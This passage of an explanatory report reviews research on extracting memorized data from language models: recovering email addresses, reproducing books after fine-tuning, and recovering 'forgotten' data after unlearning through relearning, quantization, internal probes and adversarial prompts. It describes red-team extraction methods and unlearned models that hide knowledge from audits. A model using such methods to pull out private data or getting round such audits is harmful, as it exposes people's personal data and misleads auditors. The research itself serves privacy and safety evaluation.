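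Whether a model reveals an address depends on the text used in later training. For four of these addresses, the researchers repeated the later training seven times with fresh text, and the address became extractable in only about 36% of the runs. In 177 cases of assisted memorization, they then removed from the later text anything that contained the names in those addresses. After retraining, all but 10 of the addresses stopped appearing. Training a model on one person's address can thus make it reveal the address of someone else with the same name.

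Some of these addresses may be lucky guesses too. The test counts any address in the output that also occurs in the training data, and a model could produce a few of those by combining common names with a familiar domain.

Adding more people's data had a similar effect. The researchers trained ten models on growing shares of one pool of addresses, with the first tenth included in all ten training sets. As they added the rest, the number of addresses extracted from that first tenth rose by a factor of up to about 7.5.

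Removing some people's data before fine-tuning can expose other people's. Borkar and colleagues deleted every address they had extracted, fine-tuned the base model again on what was left, and repeated the same prompts. The model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced other people's instead. It took four rounds of deletion and retraining before these prompts produced no new addresses. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. The researchers then trained five more models with nothing deleted, and these revealed fewer addresses, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the result.

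The newly exposed addresses had been close to extractable from the start, since the original model already gave them higher probabilities than the addresses that no model ever output. This complicates deletion requests. Retraining without a person's data is the standard for removing it, and it did protect the people whose addresses the researchers deleted, but it also exposed the addresses of some people whose data remained.

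### Recovery without genuine records

An attacker needs a few real records to start using Janus. Akkus, Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues (2024), in *Generated Data with Fake Privacy*, instead fine-tuned Pythia models on emails generated by a larger Pythia model. Developers sometimes choose generated data because they expect it to be safer than real data, but this fine-tuning raised the rate of successful extraction of personal data by more than 20%. The larger model had been trained on the Enron emails, so the generated emails may have contained some real details.

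In *Sleeping Secrets* (October 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues controlled more tightly what each model had seen. They took 3,000 real addresses from the Enron emails and created a name for each from the part before the @ sign, so alice.smith became Alice Smith. They trained each model on these pairs and then on Wikipedia articles. The Wikipedia training made the model give fewer correct addresses. The researchers set aside 100 of the pairs as targets for the recovery test.

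ReGap uses the model's own answers as training data. The model generates several addresses for each name on a list. The researchers keep the 50 answers to which the model assigns the highest average probability per token, without checking whether any are right. They fine-tune the model on these answers with LoRA, then prompt it for the 100 target addresses.

They tried this on six models with 0.1 to 4 billion parameters. The table shows how many of the 100 target addresses each model gave correctly after fine-tuning, averaged over three runs. For comparison, they also fine-tuned on 50 of the model's answers chosen at random, and on 50 genuine pairs that were not among the targets.

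| Model | Before fine-tuning | Random answers | ReGap | Genuine pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 23 | 39.0 | 40.3 | 46.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 42 | 53.0 | 63.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-2 Large | 55 | 60.0 | 72.0 | 77.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 21 | 23.3 | 30.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52 | 57.3 | 58.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40 | 50.3 | 53.3 | no matched run |

ReGap improved recovery on every model, by 6 to 21 percentage points. Genuine pairs worked better in every matched comparison, and much better on OPT-1.3B. Random answers also helped, so choosing the most probable answers accounts for only part of the gain.

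Training a model on its own unchecked answers can recover addresses. The training seems to restore the general tendency to answer a name with an address, more than it teaches particular addresses. Chen and colleagues earlier proposed much the same explanation for Janus. In one experiment on GPT-2 Medium, Li and colleagues shuffled the names so that they no longer matched the answers, and recovery still reached 63%. When they replaced the names with a generic question, recovery stayed at about 41%.

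### Comparing models that had and hadn't seen the data

Three things could explain the rise from 42 to 63 correct addresses on GPT-2 Medium. The model might have recalled addresses from its earlier training. It might have become better at guessing, which is easy when the names come from the addresses. Or it might have learned some addresses from the fine-tuning data, since a few of its own proposed answers were right and could have ended up there.

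To separate recall from the other two, Li and colleagues prepared a second GPT-2 Medium in the same way but left the 100 targets out of its training. Because LoRA keeps its changes in separate matrices, they could then add the same trained matrices to both models.

| GPT-2 Medium | Before | After adding the ReGap matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen the targets | 42% | 63% |
| Had never seen the targets | 13% | 13% |

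The second model's 13 correct answers are presumably guesses, and they show how many addresses a model of this kind can get from the pattern alone. If the matrices had contained the target addresses or improved guessing in general, its score should have risen too, but it stayed at 13% in all three runs. The first model's 21 extra addresses therefore depended on its having seen the targets before. This comparison is much better evidence of recall than a high success rate alone, and neither the New York Times case nor the GPT-3.5 experiment had a similar one.

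The comparison has a weakness because Li and colleagues trained the matrices on the first model, so the matrices may simply fit that model's weights better. Training a new set on the second model would have shown whether that model could improve by guessing or fresh learning, but they didn't do this.

The researchers tested for fresh learning in another way, by running ReGap with invented names that didn't belong to anyone in the training data or the test. For each of two models, they checked all 1,500 proposed answers and the 150 they selected, and found none of the target addresses, so the models can't have copied the targets from the fine-tuning data. Recovery still rose from 42% to 57.3% on GPT-2 Medium and from 55% to 69% on GPT-2 Large. Better guessing could explain some of this gain, since the researchers didn't repeat the experiment on a model that had never seen the targets.

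### Where recovery weakens

These results come from small models and mostly from one collection of emails. The researchers also added the pairs themselves, in a separate round of training shortly before the test. An address may appear only once among the trillions of words used to train a large commercial model, and the model could retain much less of it.

Recovery also depends heavily on the link between name and address. In one test, Li and colleagues paired invented names with random 12-character strings. The model gave 95% of the strings correctly at first and 1% after the Wikipedia training, and ReGap left the figure at 1%. Account numbers and passwords are more like these random strings than like work email addresses, so the headline gains are weak evidence that ReGap could recover them.

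An earlier version of ReGap barely improved recovery of addresses outside enron.com either, raising it from 46% to 46.7%. Fine-tuning on genuine pairs raised it to 80.7%. Some of that increase may come from better guessing, but the model could clearly produce many addresses that ReGap had failed to recover.

ReGap also had almost no effect after explicit unlearning. Li and colleagues used a preference-based method, at two strengths, to make GPT-2 Medium forget the pairs. ReGap raised recovery from 71% to 71.3% at the milder strength and left it at 32% at the stronger one. They tried only one unlearning method on one model, and they didn't test whether genuine pairs would have recovered more.

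## How much of a book can later fine-tuning bring back?

Later fine-tuning can make large commercial models reproduce passages of several hundred words from books in their pretraining data. For a few well-known books, it may bring back most of the text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and colleagues report recovering up to 85–90% of a book. But in their largest set of tests, about three quarters of the matching text is in runs of fewer than ten words, and researchers disagree about how much such short matches prove.

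### Training models to expand plot summaries

Liu and colleagues trained models to expand plot summaries into full prose, a writing-assistant task that a customer might have ordinary reasons to train for. They split books into passages of roughly 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each one at about half its length. They then fine-tuned the models to write the original passage from its summary, the author's name and a word count. They trained GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through their developers' own services, and used LoRA for DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model.

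The tests covered 81 books that weren't in the fine-tuning data. For 30 of these, the model had been fine-tuned on other books by the same author. For the other 51 books, which were by 32 authors, it had been fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami. Those novels don't contain the text of *The Handmaid's Tale*, so if a model fine-tuned on them reproduces long stretches of it, the text must have been in the weights already.

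Given the same kind of summary, the original GPT-4o wrote new prose that followed the plot, and it never repeated more than 26 consecutive words of a passage. After training on Murakami, it repeated 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games*. DeepSeek-V3.1, trained on Joan Didion's other books, repeated more than 400 consecutive words of her essay on self-respect when given a summary of it.

The choice of Murakami made little difference. The researchers repeated the test with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors and got almost the same results. Training on Virginia Woolf's public-domain books also worked about as well, though they tried it only on *The Handmaid's Tale*. A provider that screens customers' training data for harmful or copyrighted text would have no obvious reason to reject Woolf's books.

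### How the coverage score works

The 85–90% figure comes from a score that the researchers call book memorization coverage. It is much looser than the coverage measure described earlier for open-weight models, which counted only 50-token targets, so "five-word coverage" is a clearer name for it. They compute it as follows:

1. They generate 100 replies to the summary of each passage in the book.
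2. In each reply, they find every run of at least five consecutive words that also occurs anywhere in the book.
3. They cut from each run any stretch of five or more words that also appears in the prompt, and keep the rest only if it still has at least five words.
4. They mark the positions of the surviving words in the book, pooling the marks from all the replies.
5. They divide the number of marked words by the number of words in the book.

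The original GPT-4o averaged 7.36% coverage. The fine-tuned models averaged 35.2% on other books by the author they had trained on, and 48.5% on books by other authors. The second group may have scored higher because it includes many bestsellers, and coverage rose with the number of ratings a book had on the book review site Goodreads.

The table shows six of the results for GPT-4o after training on Murakami. The last two columns count only words that a single reply repeated from the passage the model was asked to write.

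| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest run | Runs over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 394 words | 249 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 467 words | 485 |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3% | 72.3% | 425 words | 551 |
| *The Client* | 7.7% | 47.2% | 20 words | 0 |
| *Beach Read* | 7.2% | 38.0% | 17 words | 0 |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3% | 25.4% | 15 words | 0 |

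Only three of the 243 combinations of book and model reach 85% coverage: GPT-4o on *Coraline* and *Twilight*, and Gemini on *Sapiens*. Lower in the table, GPT-4o apparently covered nearly half of *The Client* without ever repeating more than 20 words of the passage it was asked for. Either it memorized the novel in short fragments, or many of the matches have another cause.

### Why short matches can mislead

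In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, A. Feder Cooper (2026) argues that the score is not a valid measure of memorization. Cooper led several of the book-extraction studies described earlier, and wrote the critique after current and prospective plaintiffs in copyright cases asked about citing the paper it criticizes.

The first objection is to the length of the matches. Five words is far below the usual 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The difference is larger than it looks. Suppose that at some point in a passage, each of the book's next words has an even chance of being the one the model writes. The model then matches five words in a row with probability 0.5^5, or about 3%. Over 100 replies, the chance of at least one such match is

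1 − (1 − 0.5^5)^100 ≈ 96%.

For 37 words, the same calculation gives a chance of less than one in a billion. Real words are not all equally predictable, but the example shows how 100 attempts can make an unlikely short match nearly certain.

The prompts make this worse, because a summary gives away names, events and their order. Take an invented novel that no model has ever seen, with this sentence in it:

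> Marta locked the shop at six and walked home along the canal, counting the boats.

The summary might read, "At six Marta locks up her shop and goes home by the canal, counting boats as she walks." One reply then includes "Marta locked the shop and walked home along the canal". The last six words match the novel. No five of them appear in a row in the summary, so the trimming step removes nothing, and 6 words of the novel's 15-word sentence count as memorized. If another reply begins "Marta locked the shop at six", coverage rises to 12 of 15 words, or 80%. The two matches also join into a 12-word block that neither reply contains.

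Liu and colleagues report the longest such block for each book, and for *The Hunger Games* it is 3,761 words. Some of these blocks may consist mostly of long overlapping runs, but a block's length alone doesn't show this. The longest run in a single reply is much better evidence.

Cooper found another problem in the released code for GPT-4o, which includes a system prompt telling the model to use every sentence of the summary, in order, and to leave out no detail. This pushes the model towards reconstructing the passage from the summary. The code for the other two models doesn't seem to include this instruction, which also makes comparisons between the three less reliable.

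### The missing test and the synthetic stories

Earlier book-extraction studies checked for false matches on books published after the models' training ended. Cooper points out that this study has no such test. In the closest experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on 5,736 short stories written by a GPT model instead of Murakami's novels, then tested the result on *The Handmaid's Tale*.

| Model | Coverage after Murakami | Coverage after synthetic stories | Longest run after Murakami | Longest run after synthetic stories |
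|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 19.4% | 425 words | 18 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.8% | 28.2% | 326 words | 64 words |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.6% | 20.3% | 244 words | 90 words |

Training on synthetic stories brought back clearly less of the text than training on real literary prose, even though both taught the same task in the same format with as many examples. This suggests that the task alone isn't enough to bring back the text. The difference in the longest runs is particularly hard to explain without memorization. Real literary prose seems to restore something that synthetic stories mostly do not, but nobody has shown why.

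Still, 19.4% is high coverage for an experiment that was expected to find almost nothing. In their conference abstract, Liu and colleagues called the result "near-zero extraction". Cooper objects that the same score can't mean near-zero extraction in a control and memorization of a fifth of a book elsewhere. The current abstract omits the phrase and claims only that synthetic text yields much less extraction.

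The experiment also can't show how many of the matches are false. It changes the fine-tuning data, but the test book was probably still in the models' earlier training data, so some of the 19.4% may be real memorization. On the other hand, fine-tuning on real novels might make a model better at turning a detailed summary into novel-like wording, which would produce more false matches than fine-tuning on synthetic stories does.

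### What the newer controls show

The current version of the paper adds two controls for chance. In one, Liu and colleagues compared 90 pairs of unrelated books and found that five-word coverage averaged 0.9%. In the other, they scored a fine-tuned model's replies about one book against a different book, and the average was 11.1%.

That second number is higher than the original GPT-4o's average of 7.36% on books whose plots it had just been given. The original model's prose was ornate and full of stock metaphors, while a model trained on novels writes more like a novelist and so probably uses more of the phrases that novels share. Part of the rise after fine-tuning would then come from a change of style.

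Even 11.1% may be too low as an estimate of false matches. This control scores each reply against an unrelated book, whose summary the model wasn't given, so it can't detect matches due to the summary, as in the Marta example. Neither control uses books that the models had never seen. Coverage of 20% or 25% is therefore weak evidence of memorization. The 72% coverage for *The Handmaid's Tale* is much harder to explain as false matches, especially with 551 runs of more than 20 words.

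Liu and colleagues also tested whether the summaries revealed the text. On average, a summary contained 57% of the proper names in a passage and 20% of its other significant words. Across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, neither this overlap nor two broader measures of similarity correlated much with the length of the longest match a model produced (every correlation was between −0.04 and 0.09). This is good evidence that the summaries don't cause the long matches. But Cooper's objection concerns only the short ones, and a summary could help a model produce dozens of those without making its longest match any longer.

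In the tests on other authors' books, 76.6% of covered positions are in runs of 5 to 9 words, and 5.6% are in runs of 50 words or more. Since average coverage in those tests was 48.5%, runs of 50 words or more make up very roughly 3% of a typical book. The paper states that coverage is "not from short generic matches". Its own figures show that most of the matches are short, although short matches needn't be generic.

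However, averages hide the books that matter most here, because the same score can describe a book that a model has largely memorized and one for which there is little sound evidence of memorization. Long spans cover 68.9% of *Coraline*, so its high score mostly reflects real memorization. By contrast, Cooper counted 24 combinations of book and model with coverage between 20% and 51% but no run of more than 20 words.

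### What both sides accept

Nobody disputes the long runs, which Cooper calls genuine extraction. Cooper also agrees that fine-tuning can reveal text memorized in earlier training, as it did in the ChatGPT experiments by Nasr and colleagues, and thinks it "very plausible" that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of undiscovered memorization in leading models. The disagreement is about whether this study measured that much memorization.

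The prompt could hardly have supplied some of the long runs, because they came from a different part of the book than the one it summarized. This was true of 39.9% of GPT-4o's distinct runs longer than 20 words, 21.1% of Gemini's and 14.3% of DeepSeek's. For example, when Liu and colleagues gave Gemini a summary of a late passage about hospital records in Didion's *The Year of Magical Thinking*, it produced a long stretch of the book's opening pages.

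The passages that surfaced this way tended to resemble the summary in meaning. They were 4.4 times as likely as randomly chosen passages to be among the tenth of the book most similar to it. The researchers think that models store related passages close together, and that fine-tuning makes whole groups of them easier to recall. The pattern fits that idea but doesn't establish how the weights store passages. It also suggests that a writer who trains a model to imitate an author may get that author's actual sentences without asking for them or recognizing them.

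### The same model before and after alignment

OpenAI has not released the base version of GPT-4o, so outsiders can't check how much of a book it could reproduce before alignment training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is open-weight, which let Liu and colleagues compare three stages of the model on several books.

| Stage of Llama 3.1 405B | Five-word coverage |
|---|---|
| Base model | up to 92.0% |
| After alignment training | 10.5–24.5% |
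| After further fine-tuning | 49.7–80.3% |

The base model reproduced stretches of up to 2,680 words. After alignment, coverage fell to about the level that controls on other models suggest false matches alone would produce. Someone testing only the aligned model might reasonably have concluded that it had memorized very little. Further fine-tuning on different books restored most of the coverage. Two French novels showed the same pattern.

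This is the study's clearest evidence that alignment training suppresses memorized books rather than removing them. The recovery is also fuller than what Nasr and colleagues got from Llama 2 Chat, though they used a stricter measure and a different kind of training.

The objections to five-word coverage apply here too. A score of 80.3% is far above any estimate of the false matches, but 49.7% is close to what GPT-4o scored on *The Client* with no long runs. Coverage also did not return to the base model's highest level, so alignment training may have erased some of the text, as with Llama 2 Chat.

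### Filters and cost

Fine-tuning changed Gemini's weights, but Google's output filter stayed in place. The filter often returned an empty reply with a code for detected recitation, sometimes naming the book. Liu and colleagues saw this with *Sapiens*, *Twilight*, *Fifty Shades of Grey* and others. The filter may be one reason why Gemini produced only 69 runs of more than 20 words from *Fifty Shades of Grey*, while GPT-4o produced 716. But it still let through 1,379 such runs from *Sapiens*.

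The method is also an expensive way to extract a book. Cooper estimates that the full study generated more than 24,000 books' worth of text, and that the GPT-4o replies alone cost at least $11,500, or about $140 per book. Fine-tuning GPT-4o added only about $300. The method also requires a copy of the book, both to write the summaries and to pick the matching fragments out of the replies. Ahmed and colleagues extracted a near-complete *Harry Potter*, in order and without fine-tuning, for about $120.

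Cost matters a great deal for whether such output could replace sales of a book, one of the questions in the copyright cases, but it doesn't affect whether the text is in the weights. Someone who only wants to know whether a model has memorized a particular passage could test that passage alone, for a small fraction of the price.

### Where the text came from

To keep these books out of a model, developers would need to know how the books got in. Liu and colleagues found 80 of the 81 books in Books3 or in Library Genesis, another pirated collection. They also searched two collections of web text totaling more than 8 trillion tokens for the 50 longest passages they had extracted from each book. Around 90% of the very longest passages had no exact match. The researchers take this as circumstantial evidence that some of the models trained on complete pirated copies.

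The evidence is weaker than the 90% suggests. When the researchers ignored capital letters and punctuation, only about 13% of passages longer than 150 words were missing from both collections, and some of those were probably there too. The paper's example of a missing passage, from *Divergent*, appears on a website in one of the collections, but the search missed it because stray formatting interrupts the text. A developer could therefore delete every pirated book file from its training data and still train a model on long stretches of the same books.

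## Does training a model to forget delete the data?

Published tests suggest that training a model to forget data usually doesn't delete it. Unlearning by fine-tuning deliberately tries to make a model forget chosen data, whereas alignment training suppresses memorized text as a side effect. Researchers have recovered much of the data targeted by unlearning by reading a model's probabilities in an unusual way, training the model a little more, or rewording their questions. Further training recovered almost nothing from a few unlearned models, but no method in these studies has passed every kind of test.

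### How unlearning by fine-tuning works

The developer collects the data that the model should forget, called the forget set, and a sample of other data, called the retain set, which helps the model keep its other abilities. Hu and colleagues, whose 2026 paper supplied the h, π and g notation, write many of the methods as one objective with two terms:

(average of ℓ over the forget set) + λ × (average of R over the retain set)

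Training adjusts the weights to maximize this total. The first term grows as the model does worse on the forget set, and the second grows as the model behaves more normally on the retain set. The coefficient λ sets how much the second term counts.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, uses the ordinary training loss as ℓ and drops the second term. Pretraining lowers the loss on each token, whereas gradient ascent raises it, with no natural stopping point. The loss reaches 13.8 when the correct token has a probability of one in a million, and it keeps rising as the probability approaches zero. Too much gradient ascent can ruin a model. When Hu and colleagues asked one of their models for a fictional man's blood type, it repeated the word "postal".

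Negative preference optimization (NPO) puts a ceiling on the first term. Let r be the probability of the unwanted answer now, divided by its probability under the original model. Then

ℓ = −(2/γ) × ln(1 + r^γ)

where γ is a positive setting. Training starts at r = 1. As r falls towards zero, ℓ rises towards zero and can go no higher, so the model has less and less to gain. With γ = 1, the push against the answer drops to about 18% of its initial strength once the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and to 2% once it is a hundredth as likely.

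Hu and colleagues tested these two methods and three others.

| Method | Effect on the forget set | Effect on the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss | None |
| Gradient difference | Raises the loss | Keeps the loss low |
| Gradient ascent with KL | Raises the loss | Keeps the probabilities close to the original model's |
| Preference optimization | Teaches replies such as "I don't know" | Keeps the loss low |
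| NPO | Lowers the answer's probability, with a ceiling | Either of the two above |

All five change the weights, unlike methods that try to make a model forget by means of a prompt.

### Why a retrained model is the standard

The goal of unlearning is for a model to do no better or worse than chance on questions about the forget set. A model retrained without that set shows what chance performance is for each question. If asked for a stranger's blood type, it would guess correctly about one time in eight, because there are eight types. A model that never gives the correct type must still contain some information about it, or it couldn't avoid it so reliably.

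Because retraining a large model is expensive, researchers make the comparison on a small scale. They fine-tune one copy of a model on invented facts, which can't be anywhere else in its training data, and a second copy, the retain-only model, on all of these facts except the forget set. Many studies use the TOFU dataset, which has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors.

### Reading the least likely characters

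Hu and colleagues built a similar dataset of private records. They invented 400 people and gave each a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They worded each question four ways, which gave 6,400 question-answer pairs. They fine-tuned two open models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, until the models reproduced every answer word for word, then used the five methods to make them forget a few of the records.

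After gradient ascent with KL, DeepSeek-7B seemed to have forgotten the postcodes completely and produced a meaningless string of digits when asked for one. The researchers then gave it the question and the beginning of the answer, up to where the postcode belonged. At each position, they took the least likely character of the type a postcode allows there, a letter or a digit. This recovered up to 97% of the characters in the "forgotten" postcodes, though the test covered only five people's postcodes.

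Gradient ascent often makes the correct character the least likely one. It lowers the correct token's score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is that token's probability, so the push gets stronger as p shrinks. It also raises every other token's score, but only in proportion to that token's own probability, so unlikely tokens barely move. Suppose the next character of a postcode is 5. A model that had never seen the postcode would give each of the ten digits a probability of roughly 10%. After gradient ascent, the 5 is far less likely than the other nine digits, so even someone who doesn't know the postcode can spot it.

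The retain-only model did not show this pattern. Taking its least likely characters left its error unchanged on postcodes and insurance numbers and changed it only slightly on the other two attributes.

This kind of recovery requires the probabilities of very unlikely tokens, which an ordinary chatbot user can't see. It also requires knowing the format of the data, because the least likely token in the whole vocabulary could be almost anything. It matters mainly for open-weight models and for auditors checking whether a company has honoured a deletion request.

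Preference optimization failed in a simpler way. It had trained the model to produce "I don't know" answers, so once the researchers supplied the beginning of the answer, the most likely characters were usually correct. On DeepSeek-7B, the error fell from 82% to 3% for years of birth and from 85% to 10% for blood types. It fell less for insurance numbers, from 53% to 33%.

Refusals can also reveal whom a model was supposed to forget. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) used only ordinary queries and some of the data the models had retained. Across three unlearning methods, they identified every forgotten person or topic and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions. Someone who asks a company to forget them may not want others to discover the request.

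NPO did best in the tests by Hu and colleagues. Its error on years of birth was 55%, close to the 49% or so that random guesses between 1975 and 2005 would score on their measure. Hu and colleagues took the 55% as a sign of incomplete forgetting, but NPO may have come closer to real forgetting than gradient ascent did. Gradient ascent scored 100% partly because the measure counts a reply of "5555555555" as a very wrong year.

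Some trace of the postcodes remained after NPO. Hu and colleagues had the model list its most likely postcodes. For lists of ten or more, the closest candidate was nearer to the true postcode than the closest of the same number of random guesses. This is little use to an attacker, who wouldn't know which candidate was closest.

Higher learning rates, which change the weights more at each step, made the forgotten data harder to recover from some models. But those models also lost much of their accuracy on the records they were meant to keep, in one case nearly all of it.

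### Bringing the data back with more training

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024; a different Hu) tried to recover forgotten facts by fine-tuning on text that didn't contain them, a method they call benign relearning. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small open model, forget ten of the TOFU authors. They then fine-tuned it on facts about those ten, excluding any that mentioned one chosen book by each, and asked it about those books.

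For one invented author, the original model gave the missing book's title as "Le Petit Sultan". The unlearned model gave "Tensor Law", but after relearning it gave "Le Petit Sultan" again. Because the author is invented, the title must have remained in the weights after unlearning. After light unlearning, the researchers recovered the missing titles more than 70% of the time. Recovery was harder after heavier unlearning or more than about 40 steps of relearning.

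In another test, on hazardous knowledge, GPT-4's rating of a model's answer to one question about a dangerous pathogen fell from 8 to 1 after unlearning and returned to 8 after the model was fine-tuned on two public articles. The rating measures relevance, so it doesn't establish that the technical details were right.

The text used for relearning may not need to be about the forgotten subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that shared topics play a limited role and that similar sentence structure matters more. Varying the wording of the forget set made relearning less effective and unlearning faster. Similarly, Li and colleagues recovered email addresses even after shuffling the names in their fine-tuning data. But their method recovered almost nothing after explicit unlearning, so more training doesn't always bring data back.

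Fast relearning doesn't by itself prove that the information was still in the model. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) cites earlier work in which a model that had lost a concept quickly relearned it by repurposing neurons with similar meanings. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a stricter test in 2024. They split the forgotten facts into two groups, so that knowing one group would not help in working out the other, then fine-tuned the model on the first group and tested it on the second. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a forum post about the study, explains that one dataset paired random names with random years of birth. For another, the researchers removed questions that tested a skill or repeated a fact.

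Their abstract, on the website of the MATS research programme, reports that this recovered 88% of the models' pre-unlearning accuracy on information learned in pretraining. Repurposed neurons can't supply a fact that isn't stated or implied in the new training data, so the recovery is good evidence that most of the facts had stayed in the weights.

Deeb and Roger add that unlearning may look more robust than it is when the facts come from an extra round of fine-tuning. This warning applies to TOFU and to the private records of the 400 invented people, so those studies may underestimate how much pretraining data is recoverable. It is less certain that the warning extends to an address that a model saw once in pretraining, because the model may hardly have learned it.

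Later training can also repair damage that has little to do with the forgotten data. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that unlearning with gradient ascent broke Zephyr-7B, another open model, and that further training partly fixed it. The further training raised the model's accuracy on hazardous questions by 17 percentage points, but it also raised accuracy on general questions from 26% to 55%.

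Most of the other gains in those tests were not repairs of this kind. On three of the four models, accuracy rose most after the extra training for the methods that had looked best before it. One of these was representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which redirects the network's internal signals for text like the forget set. On Zephyr-7B, RMU had cut accuracy on the hazardous questions to near chance, and the extra training raised it by 28 points.

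### Rounding the weights

Developers often quantize a model, storing its weights at lower numerical precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. In 2025 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that quantization alone could bring back knowledge a model had been trained to forget. Unlearning that protects a model's other abilities tends to change each weight only slightly, and rounding can erase the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.431 to 0.428, both values round to 0.43.

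That effect barely carried over to private records. Hu, Tian and colleagues quantized models that had unlearned years of birth or insurance numbers through four of the methods. At four bits per weight, quantization alone never lowered the error by more than 3 percentage points. The researchers attribute the difference to private records being isolated facts. The amount of training may also matter, since three of the four models that had unlearned insurance numbers went through the forget set at least 100 times. The resulting changes to the weights may be too large for rounding to erase.

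Four-bit rounding made the trace in the least likely digits much harder to read. After unlearning with gradient difference, reading those digits gave an error of only 16% on insurance numbers at full precision, but 82% at four bits. The trace was still readable at eight bits.

### An audit of 398 unlearned models

In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for forgotten facts inside the network instead of in its output. They audited 398 publicly available models that had unlearned some of the TOFU authors by eight different methods. Each probe referred to a forgotten author without naming them. When a model didn't produce the name, the researchers used the signals in its middle and later layers to estimate which tokens those signals made more likely. They counted the author as accessible if part of the name was among the top ten tokens at any point they checked.

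They scaled the results so that a retain-only model scores 0 and the original model scores 1. The median score was 0.69. About 85% of the models scored above the retain-only model, and 73% did so by a statistically significant margin.

NPO again did best, with a median of 0, although about a quarter of its models still scored significantly above the retain-only level. One form of training on "I don't know" answers had a median of 1.00. By this measure, it changed the model's reply but not its internal access to the name, which is consistent with the failure of preference optimization on private records.

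The score also predicted how models responded to further training. Song and colleagues fine-tuned a sample of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the others, giving a retain-only model the same training for comparison. Models with higher scores needed fewer steps to recover (a correlation of −0.70) and recovered more facts (0.35). The second correlation was only 0.18 among models that had passed the usual forgetting test, which are the ones a developer would most want to check. Predictions of which individual facts would return were close to chance.

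Song and colleagues tried to lower models' audit scores by adding a penalty for accessible names to the unlearning objective. With the strongest penalty, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that came back after further training rose from 28.3% to 38.7%.

The penalty applies only to what the audit can read. A model can satisfy it by encoding the link to an author in a form the audit misses, which may take a smaller change than deleting the link. A second audit copies internal signals from one run of a model into another to test what they cause. Its estimate of how deeply the facts had been deleted hardly changed, which supports this explanation. It is less clear why recovery got worse instead of staying the same, but the penalty may have competed with the rest of the unlearning objective.

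The same experiments are the best evidence that fine-tuning can come close to removing data. Song and colleagues compared versions of two methods that the second audit had rated as deep or shallow. With gradient difference, further training brought back 80% of the facts in the shallow version and 2.5% in the deep version. With RMU, it brought back 69.5% in the shallow version and none in the deep version. The deep version of gradient difference also remained more useful for general tasks than the shallow one. RMU's poor results on Zephyr-7B may therefore be due as much to its settings as to the method.

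Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that had unlearned hacking knowledge and also concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than delete it. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), some of the models scored close to chance when choosing between answers labelled A to D. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

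The report describes two ways that training a model to forget can hide information. In some models, text about cybersecurity triggers signals that disrupt the rest of the computation. In others, the answer seems to form in the middle layers but is suppressed just before the output. In a few models, restoring several dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the correct answers rank first again.

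### Asking in a different way

Most of these tests need access to a model's weights or probabilities, or permission to train it. In November 2026 Microsoft Research publicized a study that used only prompts, in the blog post *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*. The underlying paper is by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft: Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*

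They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on all 200 TOFU authors and used four methods to make it forget two of them. A second model then wrote prompts designed to get the facts back, and revised them when they failed. It claimed authority in some prompts, asked the model to play a role in others, and reworded the question in the rest. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak. Forget quality is a standard score for how closely a model matches a retain-only model on ordinary questions, where 1 is best.

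| Method | Forget quality | Replies judged to leak |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO (a simpler NPO) | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO (also trains on plausible false answers) | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | not applicable | 87.5% |

The 84.3% figure is for RMU, which also had the lowest forget quality of the four methods. For the three methods that did well on the standard test, the rate was at most about 75%, which is still close to the rate with no unlearning.

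Some of the leaks are clearly genuine. One AltPO reply repeated the original answer's exact words about an invented author winning the Prix Goncourt, and an NPO reply reproduced a long sentence about the influence of another author's parents.

But the rates probably include many guesses. In the paper's main example, the model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, but anyone could guess that from the name. In another case, the model made up jobs for the same author's parents, got both wrong, and still received a leak score of 0.739. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the automatic judgement on seven.

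Gupta and colleagues do not report results for the same prompts on a retain-only model, which would have shown how often a model with no knowledge of the two authors appears to leak. The share of the 72.8% to 84.3% that comes from memory is therefore unknown. The study also covers only 40 questions and one small model.

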